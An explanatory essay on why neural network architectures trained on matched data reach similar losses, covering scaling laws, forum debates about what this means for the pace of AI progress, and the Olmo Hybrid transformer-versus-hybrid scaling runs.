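# Why different neural architectures reach similar benchmark results, and what this says about AI progress

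## The observation and what it could mean

Neural networks with different designs often reach nearly the same results when they are the same size and researchers train them on the same data. For example, *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a DeltaNet, a network that keeps a running memory of fixed size. After training on the same 15 billion tokens of web text, the transformer had a prediction error of 2.349 and the DeltaNet 2.334.

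Results like this one could mean two things for AI progress. On the common-bottleneck reading, the architectures perform similarly because they share a limit in the data, the training task or the hardware, and a new architecture will not remove it. On the many-routes reading, many designs work about equally well, so progress does not depend on any one of them, and the failure of one line of research would not stop the others.

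### What the comparisons measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Its architecture, which is fixed before training, is the set of operations the function applies and how they connect. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times.

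For a language model, the examples are texts cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss, or average prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2.349 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9.5 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 2.334 to about 9.7 percent. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice exam. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training.

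Whether a gap of 0.015 is small depends on what else changes the loss. When Cerruti and colleagues trained their transformer with a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, the loss rose from 2.349 to 2.413. That increase is about four times the gap between the two architectures, though each figure comes from a single run. A fair test of architectures therefore has to be a matched comparison, with the same data and comparable computation and tuning.

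### Six families of architecture

The multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, consists of layers of units, with each unit taking input from every unit in the previous layer. The connections are the same for neighbouring pixels as for pixels in opposite corners of a picture, so the network has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels are more closely related.

A convolutional network slides one small grid of weights, the kernel, across the whole image to detect the same local pattern everywhere. A single layer connects only nearby positions, so it takes several layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. This built-in preference for local patterns is an inductive bias, a property of the architecture that makes some things easier to learn than others, whatever the training data. Inductive biases can vary in strength. For example, *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) describes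 a way to add the locality of a convolution to a perceptron in adjustable amounts.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s and works through a sequence one step at a time, carrying a memory cell forward. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) describes three gates that control what enters the cell, what stays in it and what comes out. Each step needs the output of the previous step, so a chip cannot process all the positions of a training text at once.

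*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removes this obstacle. In a language model's attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value. The output for a token is an average of the values of that token and all earlier ones, weighted by how well their keys match its query. Training can process all positions in parallel. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store its entire context when in use.

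Like earlier recurrent networks, a linear recurrent network has a memory of fixed size, but its update rule is simple enough for chips to compute many steps in parallel during training. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that attention does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent network has to fit it into a finite state. In their design, also called Mamba, the current token determines what the state retains. DeltaNet stores only the difference between a new value and what its memory would already return, and Gated DeltaNet adds a learned rate of forgetting.

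A hybrid model mixes attention layers with linear recurrent layers. The attention layers can look up exact details from far back in the text, and the recurrent layers keep a running summary using little compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer with a hybrid that has three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) for every attention layer.

### Coefficients and exponents

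A comparison at one size gives one pair of numbers. To say how two architectures compare over a range of sizes, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from parameters and data. The usual form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

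The coefficients A and B set how much scale a given loss requires, and the exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls as scale grows. With β = 0.25, for instance, halving the data term takes sixteen times as much data.

E should depend only on the text and the prediction task, so it should be the same for every architecture. But researchers estimate it by extrapolating from models whose loss is well above it, and they often fit it separately for each architecture. Poor tuning can also distort the fit. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five-parameter formula only to the best run at each combination of N and D, because the effect of a badly chosen learning rate could otherwise be mistaken for a property of the model.

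An invented example shows the different effects of coefficients and exponents. Suppose three architectures, P, Q and R, share an irreducible loss of 1.7 and are all so large that the parameter term hardly matters. P has B = 100 and β = 0.25. Q has a lower coefficient, B = 80, with the same exponent. R has a higher exponent, β = 0.30, and a coefficient of 251, so it starts at the same loss as P. The saving in the table is the number of tokens P used divided by the number the other architecture needs to reach the same loss.

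| Training tokens | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Loss of R | Saving with Q | Saving with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.70 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.4× | 1.0× |
| 10 billion | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.4× | 2.2× |
| 1 trillion | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 2.4× | 4.6× |

Q reduces the data required by the same factor at every scale. Solving the formula for D, as Merrill and colleagues do, shows that dividing B by k divides the data required by k^(1/β), which here is 1.25 to the fourth power, or about 2.4. R saves no data at the start, but its savings grow with every increase in scale.

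The losses alone would be misleading. Q's lead over P shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02 because both architectures are approaching the same floor, even though Q needs the same fraction of P's data throughout. Two models can therefore perform almost identically at large scale while one needs less than half the data to reach the same loss. Q and R tie at 1.95 at 10 billion tokens, and nobody could tell from that result alone that R will pull ahead. Only runs across a wide range of scales can distinguish a difference in coefficient from a difference in exponent.

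In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure savings in units of computation instead of data. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to match an old method's performance. This gain changes with the size of the training run if the two methods' scaling laws have different exponents, but is constant if only the coefficients differ.

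### Five explanations of similar results

The data could be one cause, because a network cannot learn information that its training text does not contain. The floor E is the clearest example of this limit, but it cannot by itself explain why two models tie when both finish well above it. To explain such a tie, the data would also have to determine how fast the loss falls. This might happen if common patterns are quick to learn and rare ones need many more examples, whatever the architecture.

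The training task may also impose a limit, even when the data is rich. Next-token prediction rewards average accuracy across tokens, many of which are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or a name that appeared one line earlier. An architecture that was better at following a long argument would improve on only a small share of tokens, so the average would barely change. Researchers could distinguish this from a data limit by keeping the same documents and changing the training task. That is hard to do cleanly because a new task often brings new data with it.

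Hardware can lead different architectures to similar results in two ways. First, architectures with the same compute budget face the same limit on parameters and data. Second, current chips favour certain operations, especially large matrix multiplications that run in parallel, so the designs that anyone can afford to train at scale tend to perform similar computations. Vaswani and colleagues show that a recurrent layer needs as many sequential steps as the sequence has positions, whereas an attention layer needs a constant number. Whether two architectures tie also depends on what the comparison holds equal. The DeltaNet in the opening example processed about 12 percent more training tokens per second than the transformer, so matching it after the same number of tokens did not mean matching it after the same training time.

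The architectures may also differ in ways the tests fail to detect. Two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly could get different results on as many as 400 of them, if they never miss the same question. Chance also affects scores, and on a 1,000-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. A test cannot rank models that all score close to full marks. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) breaks the loss down by type of token to find differences that such tests can miss.

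Finally, a network may need only a few things to learn well: a path by which information can travel between distant positions, enough parameters, a structure that carries the training signal through many layers, and operations that run fast. Any design that meets these requirements would then learn roughly the same things from the same examples, and the remaining choices would affect the resources it needs more than its results. This explanation can be tested only if researchers list the requirements before they run the experiment. Otherwise, they can explain any design's failure by adding a requirement that it didn't meet.

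The five explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Explanation | New architecture | New data | New training task | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of data | Little change | All architectures improve together | Little change on the same texts | Shared failures where the data lack the answer |
| Limits of the task | Little change | Slow gains from more text of the same kind | All architectures improve together, even on the same texts | Shared failures on skills that the task rarely rewards |
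| Limits of hardware | Little change among designs that suit current chips | Gains only as far as the budget for computation allows | Gains only as far as the budget allows | The ranking shifts if the test counts time or cost |
| Insensitive tests | Real differences that the score misses | Differences stay hidden | Differences stay hidden | Gaps open between models that seemed equal |
| Many designs suffice | Little change, unless the design lacks a requirement | All architectures improve, at similar rates | All architectures improve, at similar rates | Small gaps, except where a design lacks a needed operation |

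Testing a new architecture hardly helps to distinguish the five explanations in the table, because under all of them the next competent design will probably score about the same as the last one on the same data and test. Another matched comparison therefore adds little, however carefully it is run. Changing the data helps more, but we would expect all architectures to improve together whether data is the limit or many designs are workable. Changing the test is probably the most informative single step, because it requires no new training and can immediately show whether there was a tie to explain. The decisive change for the hardware explanation, which the table doesn't include, is a different chip or a larger budget with everything else kept the same.

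### Which architectures get tested

The architectures in these comparisons are not a fair sample of possible designs, although all of this assumes they are. Researchers tend to publish a new design when it matches the transformer and abandon it otherwise. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and found that one kind of transformer dominates the models with fitted scaling laws. The need to run efficiently on existing chips narrows the selection further. Gu and Dao report that earlier networks of Mamba's type left out input-dependent memory because it was too slow to compute, and that it became practical only with an algorithm written around the memory layout of graphics processors.

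The surviving architectures also share many parts. In each encoder layer of the original transformer, the attention mechanism holds about one third of the weights in the main matrices, and an ordinary perceptron holds the other two thirds, based on the dimensions Vaswani and colleagues give. Someone who replaces attention with a recurrent memory may keep that perceptron, the shortcut connections between layers, the tokeniser and the optimiser. Two architectures described as different can therefore have the same structure for most of their weights.

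This kind of selection weakens both readings. Designs that score badly drop out of view, so the remaining scores can be similar even without a common limit. A dozen successful designs are also weak evidence of how well a design chosen without regard to its score would do. If many designs suffice, variants chosen in advance and reported regardless of their results should also come close to the transformer, given equal tuning.

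### How both readings can hold

The common-bottleneck reading concerns what sets the level that the architectures reach, while the many-routes reading concerns why so many of them reach it. A shared limit can produce a tie only if several designs are good enough to reach that limit, and their being good enough doesn't explain why they all stop at the same point.

A limit may also apply only while certain conditions stay fixed. Suppose an exam question depends on a diagram, but the models receive only the text. No architecture will do better than guessing. Once the models receive the diagram in a form they can use, all of them may improve, because the bottleneck they shared was in the inputs. The bottleneck can also be in the outputs, if a model has to answer in a single token with no room for intermediate steps, or in the data or the training task. Even the "irreducible" loss E is irreducible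 only for a given distribution of text and a given prediction task.

The implications for the pace of progress depend on how easily developers can change the conditions that the experiments hold fixed. Supplying a diagram is easy, but a new training task may take a lot of computation and some ingenuity, and there may not be enough good new text. Where a condition is hard to change, having many workable architectures would not help, because the same shortage would hold all of them back.

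## What researchers have concluded from it

Much of the debate about what similar results mean for AI progress has taken place in essays and forum comments. The participants ran few experiments of their own, so their arguments are most useful for exposing assumptions that others can test.

### The case that progress is hard to stall

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (porby, 2022) gives a detailed version of the many-routes reading. Porby, a pseudonymous writer, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by about 2030.

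A transformer does a limited amount of computation in each pass and keeps no memory between passes apart from the text itself. Some numbers would be too long for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to divide in a single pass, however much it was retrained. Yet GPT-3 could write working code and, with a little help, fairly consistent stories. Gato, another transformer, performed 604 tasks with one set of weights. From this, porby infers that much of what people call intelligence may need simpler machinery than they had supposed. One reader of the copy on LessWrong objected that people cannot divide long numbers in one step either, so the contrast should not surprise anyone.

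The essay then argues that few of the transformer's parts are essential. The original design had an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output, but GPT-3 has no encoder, and BERT, a model for analysing text, has no decoder. In principle, a large enough network of plain, fully connected layers could learn everything a transformer learns, given a good optimiser, because a transformer amounts to a small part of such a network. On this view, the architecture makes learning more efficient but does not determine what the network can learn.

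There was also some direct evidence, since a recurrent network without attention had apparently matched transformers of similar size. Nobody had yet trained such a network with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, but porby doubted that one would fall behind at that scale. In porby's view, transformers dominated because they came early and were easy to train in parallel, so companies then had little need to explore anything else. Porby concluded that if many designs can reach the same level, progress is unlikely to stall for long, because other research paths can replace one that fails.

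That conclusion holds only if the lines of research fail independently. Suppose six lines of research each have a 50 percent chance of stalling, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all six stall is one in 64, or about 1.6 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance that usable text runs out and stops all of them, the chance of a general stall rises to about 31 percent. With sixty lines of research instead of six, it would still be about 30 percent.

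In a footnote to the essay, porby argues that future work can change a model's inputs, outputs or task, which is often easy and can bring large gains. This responds to the expectation that, if many architectures perform about equally well on a given task, new ones might produce fewer breakthroughs and progress might depend more on hardware and data. Having several workable architectures also gives developers more ways to build any particular model, which could make this kind of innovation easier.

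Similar results across architectures don't show how easy it is to change a model's inputs, outputs or tasks. The essay's examples also don't show how much the change of task contributed, because systems such as Gato differed from earlier transformers in their data and size as well. The claim would be doubtful if developers varied inputs, outputs and tasks for several years and performance still levelled off across every architecture.

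### Why nothing had replaced the transformer

Darcey, a graduate student in natural language processing, doubted that slightly better architectures were easy to find, reasoning that someone would otherwise have found them already. Darcey assumed that after 2017 companies such as Google had assigned some teams to scaling and others to new designs. Since the impressive new language models had all come from scaling, the teams looking for new designs had presumably had less success.

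Darcey was surprised that no architecture had overtaken the transformer, but not that a large or elaborate recurrent network could match it. Darcey thought autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time from the tokens so far, might have reached the limit of their effectiveness, but also that a better architecture might appear soon.

In reply, porby argued that a new design must be much better, particularly at large scale, to displace one that everybody understands. People who know transformers well will usually try to use them better before building a replacement. porby gave a personal example, a project to make language models easier to interpret by changing the software loop around them. The project used a transformer because a new architecture would have been a lot of work to build and less familiar to other researchers.

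Both accounts predict that the transformer will stay dominant, but they differ on what careful comparisons should find. If entrenchment is the explanation, some alternatives should slightly beat the transformer in matched comparisons and still attract few users. If nothing better is within easy reach, the alternatives should match it at best. In the comparison by Cerruti and colleagues, the DeltaNet finished 0.015 ahead of a transformer. This fits the entrenchment account, but such a small lead from single runs is weak evidence.

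Entrenchment also complicates the many-routes reading. If companies never scale up a slightly better design, nobody learns how it behaves at scale. A stall in transformers would give developers a strong reason to try the alternatives. Even if other routes exist, though, switching could take years, depending on how many of those designs someone had already trained at large scale.

### How much the transformer changed

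Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, agrees that current architectures are similar but is confident that far better ones exist, with better exponents and coefficients. In his view, the inductive biases of current designs stop mattering at scales developers can already afford, as long as signals can pass through the network without exploding or dying away. Designs can fail for many reasons, but the successful ones all meet this basic requirement. One of his examples is the deep stack of ordinary perceptron layers, which became competitive once researchers added normalisation to keep the signals within a steady range.

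If he is right, similar results among current designs are not evidence of a general ceiling, because these designs may all come from one small region of the possible designs. The similarity also doesn't help researchers find a better design. The strongest evidence against him would be two architectures that both train stably but whose scaling exponents still differ over a wide range of scales, because this would mean that their inductive biases still matter at scale.

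Gwern had argued for such a difference between LSTMs and transformers in a 2021 exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden. Christiano expected large jumps from a single innovation to be rare, and he considered the step from LSTMs to transformers too small to count as one. Gwern answered that LSTMs gain little from added size beyond about 100 million parameters. Without transformers, he argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 that failed, and progress in the field would have plateaued.

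Christiano replied that nobody can observe this alternative history, because it depends on what other researchers would have done. LSTMs combined with attention were already popular when the transformer appeared, so it was unclear which discovery Gwern wanted to remove. If other researchers would soon have arrived at something similar, the field did not depend on one invention, which supports the many-routes reading even if LSTMs alone were a dead end.

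The size of the step is also uncertain. In the same discussion, one participant checked a claimed 10- to 100-fold saving against published translation results. Depending on the calculation, the saving ranged from none to more than 300-fold, with a very large gap between French and German.

Christiano described a case in which progress would jump suddenly. Suppose existing methods stopped improving beyond 10^25 operations while researchers had 10^30 available, and a new method made training more than ten times as efficient. The jump would occur because most of the available computation had been going to waste. He also accepted that if adding layers stopped working and a clever idea then brought dramatic results, this would generally be evidence for his opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps.

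Another commenter had understood Gwern to believe that recurrent and convolutional networks would have held up with minor repairs, and asked whether he had changed his mind. The two positions are compatible if LSTMs don't meet the requirement about passing signals, for instance because information fades over long texts. But then the requirement has to be precise enough to predict which new designs will fail.

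### The task as the scarce ingredient

Rohin Shah, answering the forum question *Probability that other architectures will scale as well as Transformers?*, considered the focus on architecture misplaced. He distinguishes a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. According to the weak hypothesis, performance on an unsolved task improves with more data, a larger model and suitable tuning. He regards this as fairly uncontroversial and mostly independent of the architecture. The strong hypothesis is that there is a known architecture and a sufficiently difficult task for which four things are true:

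- Solving the task would lead to AGI.
- It is conceptually easy to make the architecture larger.
- It is easy to get more data for the task.
- More data and a larger model would solve the task with a reasonable amount of time and resources.

Shah considered it trivial to make an architecture larger, but much harder to find a task that could lead to AGI, has plenty of data and would see performance improve with more data. He thought predicting language might be such a task, and credited OpenAI with believing this and demonstrating it. He knew of no other, although he considered environments with several interacting agents a candidate. Transformers happened to be the best architecture for predicting language, but he expected other architectures to improve in the same pattern at a different level of performance.

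Shah accepts that architecture can affect both where performance starts and how fast it improves. These correspond roughly to the coefficient and the exponent in a scaling law, so when he ranks task above architecture, he assumes that competent architectures have similar exponents. Matched training runs over a wide range of sizes could show that the exponents differ.

Shah and porby largely agree about architectures but differ over how easy it is to find a better task. This may be partly because they have different kinds of change in mind. Adding images to the input, or letting a model write out its intermediate steps, is a modest change, whereas Shah was looking for a task that could take a model all the way to AGI.

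### Whether data sets the limit

Many recent designs roughly match transformers, which the AI researcher François Chollet calls "proof that architectures aren't fundamentally important" in deep learning. He describes deep learning as fitting a curve to a dataset, so the dataset is the critical factor and the details that constrain the curve's shape matter little. A commenter quoted his post, which responds to work on reviving recurrent networks, in the discussion thread opened by beefman, *Were RNNs all we needed?*

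Similar results support Chollet's claim about architectures, at least for the designs people have compared, but not his claim about data, because the comparisons keep the dataset the same. To test his view, researchers would have to vary both the data and the architecture in one experiment and check whether changing the data affects the results more.

Two readers of porby's essay gave simpler versions of the data argument. One wrote that a transformer trained on 10^30 tokens about cooking would be very good at predicting recipes and nothing else. The other compared the internet to coal, as a stock of fossilised intelligence that could run low and cause a slump in AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

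*Will scaling work* presents a sceptical forecast based on the importance of data. On this view, the available data falls short by many factors of ten, and the shortage can't be overcome unless models can learn from synthetic data or by playing against themselves. A new architecture is very unlikely to help, because it would have to improve sample efficiency (how much a model learns from each example) by far more than the move from LSTMs to transformers did. That move took more than 20 years, at a time when the easiest discoveries in deep learning had yet to be made.

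This forecast relies on a single historical interval, and far more people are searching for better methods now than in the 1990s. As porby points out, people reason better than GPT-3 without having to read 6 trillion tokens. This proves that a much more efficient learner is possible, but not that any design now under study is close to being one. An architecture that matched today's models with a hundredth of their data would directly refute the sceptical argument.

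In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the largest models were too big for the amount of text developers trained them on, which shifted attention from model size to data. Others expected a data shortage, but porby's essay described the finding as a cheaper way to better results and a new direction for research. As a way to check the data argument against events, porby asked whether in 2025 the field would view datasets as "a blocker with no promising workarounds or solutions in sight", and clearly expected it would not. The possible solutions included a focus on reasoning, learning from video and paying for more text.

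By 2025 there was at least one promising workaround. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and uses more computation on each answer, as the landmark of 2024. Within about a year, models trained to reason this way improved greatly at scientific questions and programming. Their success also counts against the claim in *Will scaling work* that nobody had shown how to raise a model's underlying abilities with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

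So porby was right about the question as worded, but it required only one promising idea. A stronger prediction, that by the end of 2023 practically every leading new model would use a technique specifically for the data problem, is hard to check because the companies disclose little about their training. The workaround changed what the models were trained to do and did not produce more human text, so it is better evidence for the footnote's claim about changing the task than for the view that text was never going to run short.

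### Whether hardware sets the limit

The essay's forecast depends heavily on computing power. porby cites a 25-fold rise in Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue between mid-2016 and mid-2022 and expects further growth from both larger purchases and better chips. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called this analysis naive, writing that moving data now takes more energy than the logical operations and that the long run of improvements known as Moore's law is coming to an end. porby admitted to leaving a lot out but did not think it would change the conclusion.

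After a May 2023 revision that covered only timelines, porby returned to hardware in a comment about seven months later. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had risen from $4.28 billion to $14.51 billion in two quarters. porby still called chip manufacturing a bottleneck, but said manufacturers were widening it as fast as they could. Revenue growth overstates the growth in computing power when prices rise and understates it when each dollar buys a faster chip.

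This position combines the two readings. Many designs work, all of them need chips, and progress continues because the supply of chips is growing. According to porby, a sustained slowdown in demand for chips from all the relevant manufacturers would be some evidence against very short timelines. A slowdown in performance per dollar would test the hardware limit more directly, because demand can fall for financial reasons while the chips keep improving.

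Gordon Seidoh Worley gave a more general reason to expect a limit. Any system whose parts have to coordinate eventually gains little from extra resources, and a transformer has to combine many parallel computations into one output. The same argument applies to other architectures, so it could explain why they all stall together. But Worley did not say at what size the limit would appear, so success at any given scale cannot count against the argument.

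### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

The shared limit could also lie in the general approach. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects large language models to level off before AI transforms society, because he thinks they are the wrong kind of algorithm for innovative science. He is less confident of this than Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. Byrnes has also moved away from an earlier version of this view. In an essay about GPT-3, he suggested with very low confidence that transformers might be unable to do certain tasks that general intelligence requires. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with most of the essay.

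Transformers, linear recurrent networks and hybrids all learn to predict text by gradually adjusting their weights. Someone who doubts this whole approach would not be surprised that they perform similarly, and would see the similarity as little evidence about what a very different kind of system could do.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness comes from an approach or from how people use it. One commenter on porby's essay, who worked on AGI research, wrote that every existing model relied on what psychologists call System 1, or fast, intuitive judgement, and that the major hurdle was reaching System 2, or slow, deliberate reasoning. Chain-of-thought training has since supplied at least part of that reasoning without replacing the transformer.

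Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI may not be far off even if it needs a new paradigm, because the timing depends on how new that paradigm has to be. The essay arranges AI systems in a family tree whose landmarks include the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor. Researchers could reuse most of what they have built if AGI branched off from the transformer, but they might have to repeat decades of work if it branched off from the perceptron.

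The intervals between these landmarks shrink from 43 years to two by the time of chain of thought in 2024. New paradigms may now be arriving faster, but this trend is weak evidence that the next interval will be short, because people who list landmarks in hindsight tend to include smaller steps from recent years.

Byrnes's expectation is easier to test. It would be less plausible if a language model did innovative science after more training of the existing kind. A plateau would support it, but only if the plateau continued after developers had tried new data, new training tasks and different inputs and outputs, since a shortage of any of these could have the same effect.

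## Language-model architectures trained under matched conditions

Rohin Shah ranks task above architecture on the assumption that architectures have similar scaling exponents, while Gwern Branwen's claim about LSTMs implies that at least one architecture has a worse exponent. Several groups have since trained competing architectures on the same text at a range of sizes. Their results fit Shah's assumption for recent designs and at least partly fit Gwern's claim about the LSTM.

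### The Olmo Hybrid scaling runs

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet with no attention, and their three-to-one hybrid of the two. They built each architecture at seven nominal sizes between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and measured the loss after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 training tokens per parameter, for a total of 35 measurements per architecture. The usual recommendation is 20 tokens per parameter.

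All five measurements at a given size come from one training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, normally falls on a schedule set for a run of fixed length, so five lengths would take five runs. Merrill and colleagues held the rate steady, lowered it to zero just before each measuring point, and raised it again afterwards. All the models trained on the same mixture of text with the same optimiser settings. The loss is an average over 11 collections of text kept out of training, including books, Wikipedia, Reddit and code.

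The models at each size have the same width and number of layers but somewhat different parameter counts, and the fits use each model's exact count. The common settings come from Olmo 3, the institute's transformer, so if they favour one of the designs, it is probably the transformer.

Merrill and colleagues first fitted all five terms of the scaling law freely. The transformer had α = 0.252 and β = 0.213, the hybrid 0.226 and 0.219, and the pure Gated DeltaNet 0.183 and 0.227. The 95 percent interval for β runs from 0.15 to 0.30 for the transformer and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the hybrid, so the exponents are statistically indistinguishable, though this doesn't show that they are equal. If β were really 0.21 for one architecture and 0.24 for another, both well within these intervals, the second architecture's saving in data would grow about 2.4-fold with every thousandfold increase in data.

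The intervals are wide because the terms of the formula can compensate for one another. Over a limited range of sizes, a curve with a low irreducible loss and a shallow slope looks much like one with a high irreducible loss and a steep slope. The pure Gated DeltaNet has the lowest irreducible loss of the three architectures in the free fit, but the highest when all three must share the same exponents.

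For a sharper comparison, Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and fitted only E, A and B. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid (interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (interval 88.7 to 102.0). B is the only one of the three coefficients whose intervals do not overlap. The pure Gated DeltaNet was in between, with a B of about 91. Their theory of scaling predicts a lower B with unchanged exponents.

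This is the study's firmest result about the coefficients, but it depends on the assumption of equal exponents. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the calculation resampled the 35 measurements as if they were independent, although each group of five came from a single run.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

Suppose the hybrid and the transformer had the same E and the same A and differed only in B. The hybrid would then reach any given loss with fewer tokens by a factor of

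(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.134^4.55 ≈ 1.77

Because the exponent β is low, a coefficient that is 12 percent lower saves about 43 percent of the data. When β is 0.22, doubling the training data removes only about 14 percent of the loss that comes from limited data. For the transformer at 5.5 trillion tokens, that part of the loss is about 0.15, so another 5.5 trillion tokens would lower the total loss by only 0.02. For an architecture, a 0.02 lead at this point is equivalent to doubling the training data.

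The same gap takes less additional text to close early in training. In the comparison by Cerruti and colleagues, the DeltaNet finished 0.015 ahead of the transformer after 15 billion tokens. Applying the coefficients above to that comparison is a rough assumption, because the text and models were different, but it suggests the transformer could have closed the gap with about 13 percent more text. After 5.5 trillion tokens, closing the same gap would take about 60 percent more.

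Whether two architectures are "similar" depends on the measure. In this example, the hybrid and the transformer differ by about 1 percent in loss at 5.5 trillion tokens, but by a factor of 1.77 in the training text they need. At a fixed model size, computation falls by the same factor as text. This saves a developer a lot of money, but it is small compared with the growth in training computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 1.77-fold increase takes about five months.

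The example simplifies the actual fit, in which the transformer's irreducible loss, E, is about 0.03 lower than the hybrid's. With all the fitted coefficients, the formula predicts almost the same loss for two 7-billion-parameter models after 5.5 trillion tokens. The difference in E is probably a fitting error, since E should depend only on the text and the task. The measured losses of the institute's 7-billion-parameter models, 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for the transformer, also suggest that the hybrid's advantage persists.

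Merrill and colleagues used the free fit to project results for larger models, which makes those results much less certain. At 7 billion parameters, they project that the transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as the hybrid, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.47. At 70 billion, the ratio is 1.89, with an interval from 0.71 to 5.81. A ratio below 1 would mean that the hybrid needs more tokens. With a budget of 10^22 operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The intervals rule out a tie only for budgets up to 10^20 operations.

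The central estimates predicted the losses of the 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 percent. For a 32-billion-parameter transformer, the error was 1.69 percent, or about 0.03 in loss, which is nearly as large as the advantage the projections are meant to detect.

### The 7-billion-parameter run

The institute also trained a full-sized hybrid, Olmo Hybrid 7B, to compare with its transformer Olmo 3 7B. It trained both on roughly 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with 49 percent fewer tokens. It matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, a 1.54-fold reduction, close to the projected 1.68. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19 to 58 percent fewer tokens to match the transformer.

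The hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters and the transformer had 6.8 billion, and they trained at about the same speed. But the hybrid was trained on a newer mixture of text, which the institute had prepared for its 32-billion-parameter transformer, and used a different learning-rate schedule. A preliminary run with the older mixture showed similar trends early in training. Even so, better text may account for part of the 49 percent.

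The hybrid also lost on some tests, and which ones depended on the stage of training.

| Stage | Test | Hybrid | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training | Mathematics | 27.0 | 23.3 |
| First stage of training | Programming | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| After more training on selected text | Programming | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| After more training on selected text | MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 43.1 | 36.6 |
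| After training on long texts | RULER, texts of 4,000 tokens | 92.2 | 95.8 |
| After training on long texts | RULER, texts of 64,000 tokens | 85.0 | 70.9 |
| After tuning as an assistant | MMLU | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| After tuning as an assistant | BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 57.3 | 69.3 |
| After tuning as an assistant | AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 10.2 | 20.4 |

RULER tests how well a model uses information from a long text. Part of the hybrid's lead at 64,000 tokens comes from its different way of handling word positions. The hybrid scored 76.9 when it used the transformer's method.

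The largest losses came after tuning, which taught the models to follow instructions and prefer better answers. Merrill and colleagues reused the tuning recipe the institute had developed for the transformer. They also found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the software ran with particular settings, possibly because small rounding errors build up in the recurrent memory. The poor reasoning results may therefore come from the recipe and the software, or they may reflect a real weakness in the hybrid. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who switches to a hybrid has to redo work that others have already done for transformers, which is the entrenchment porby described.

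### Which combinations work

Merrill and colleagues tried other designs under the same conditions, including Mamba 2, a later version of Mamba. They measured how well each model predicted the answers to a set of benchmark questions, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. At a nominal 1 billion parameters, the transformer scored 0.682 and the pure Gated DeltaNet 0.677. Hybrids with one, three or seven Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675. Mamba 2 did clearly worse at 0.718, and adding attention layers lowered its score only to 0.698.

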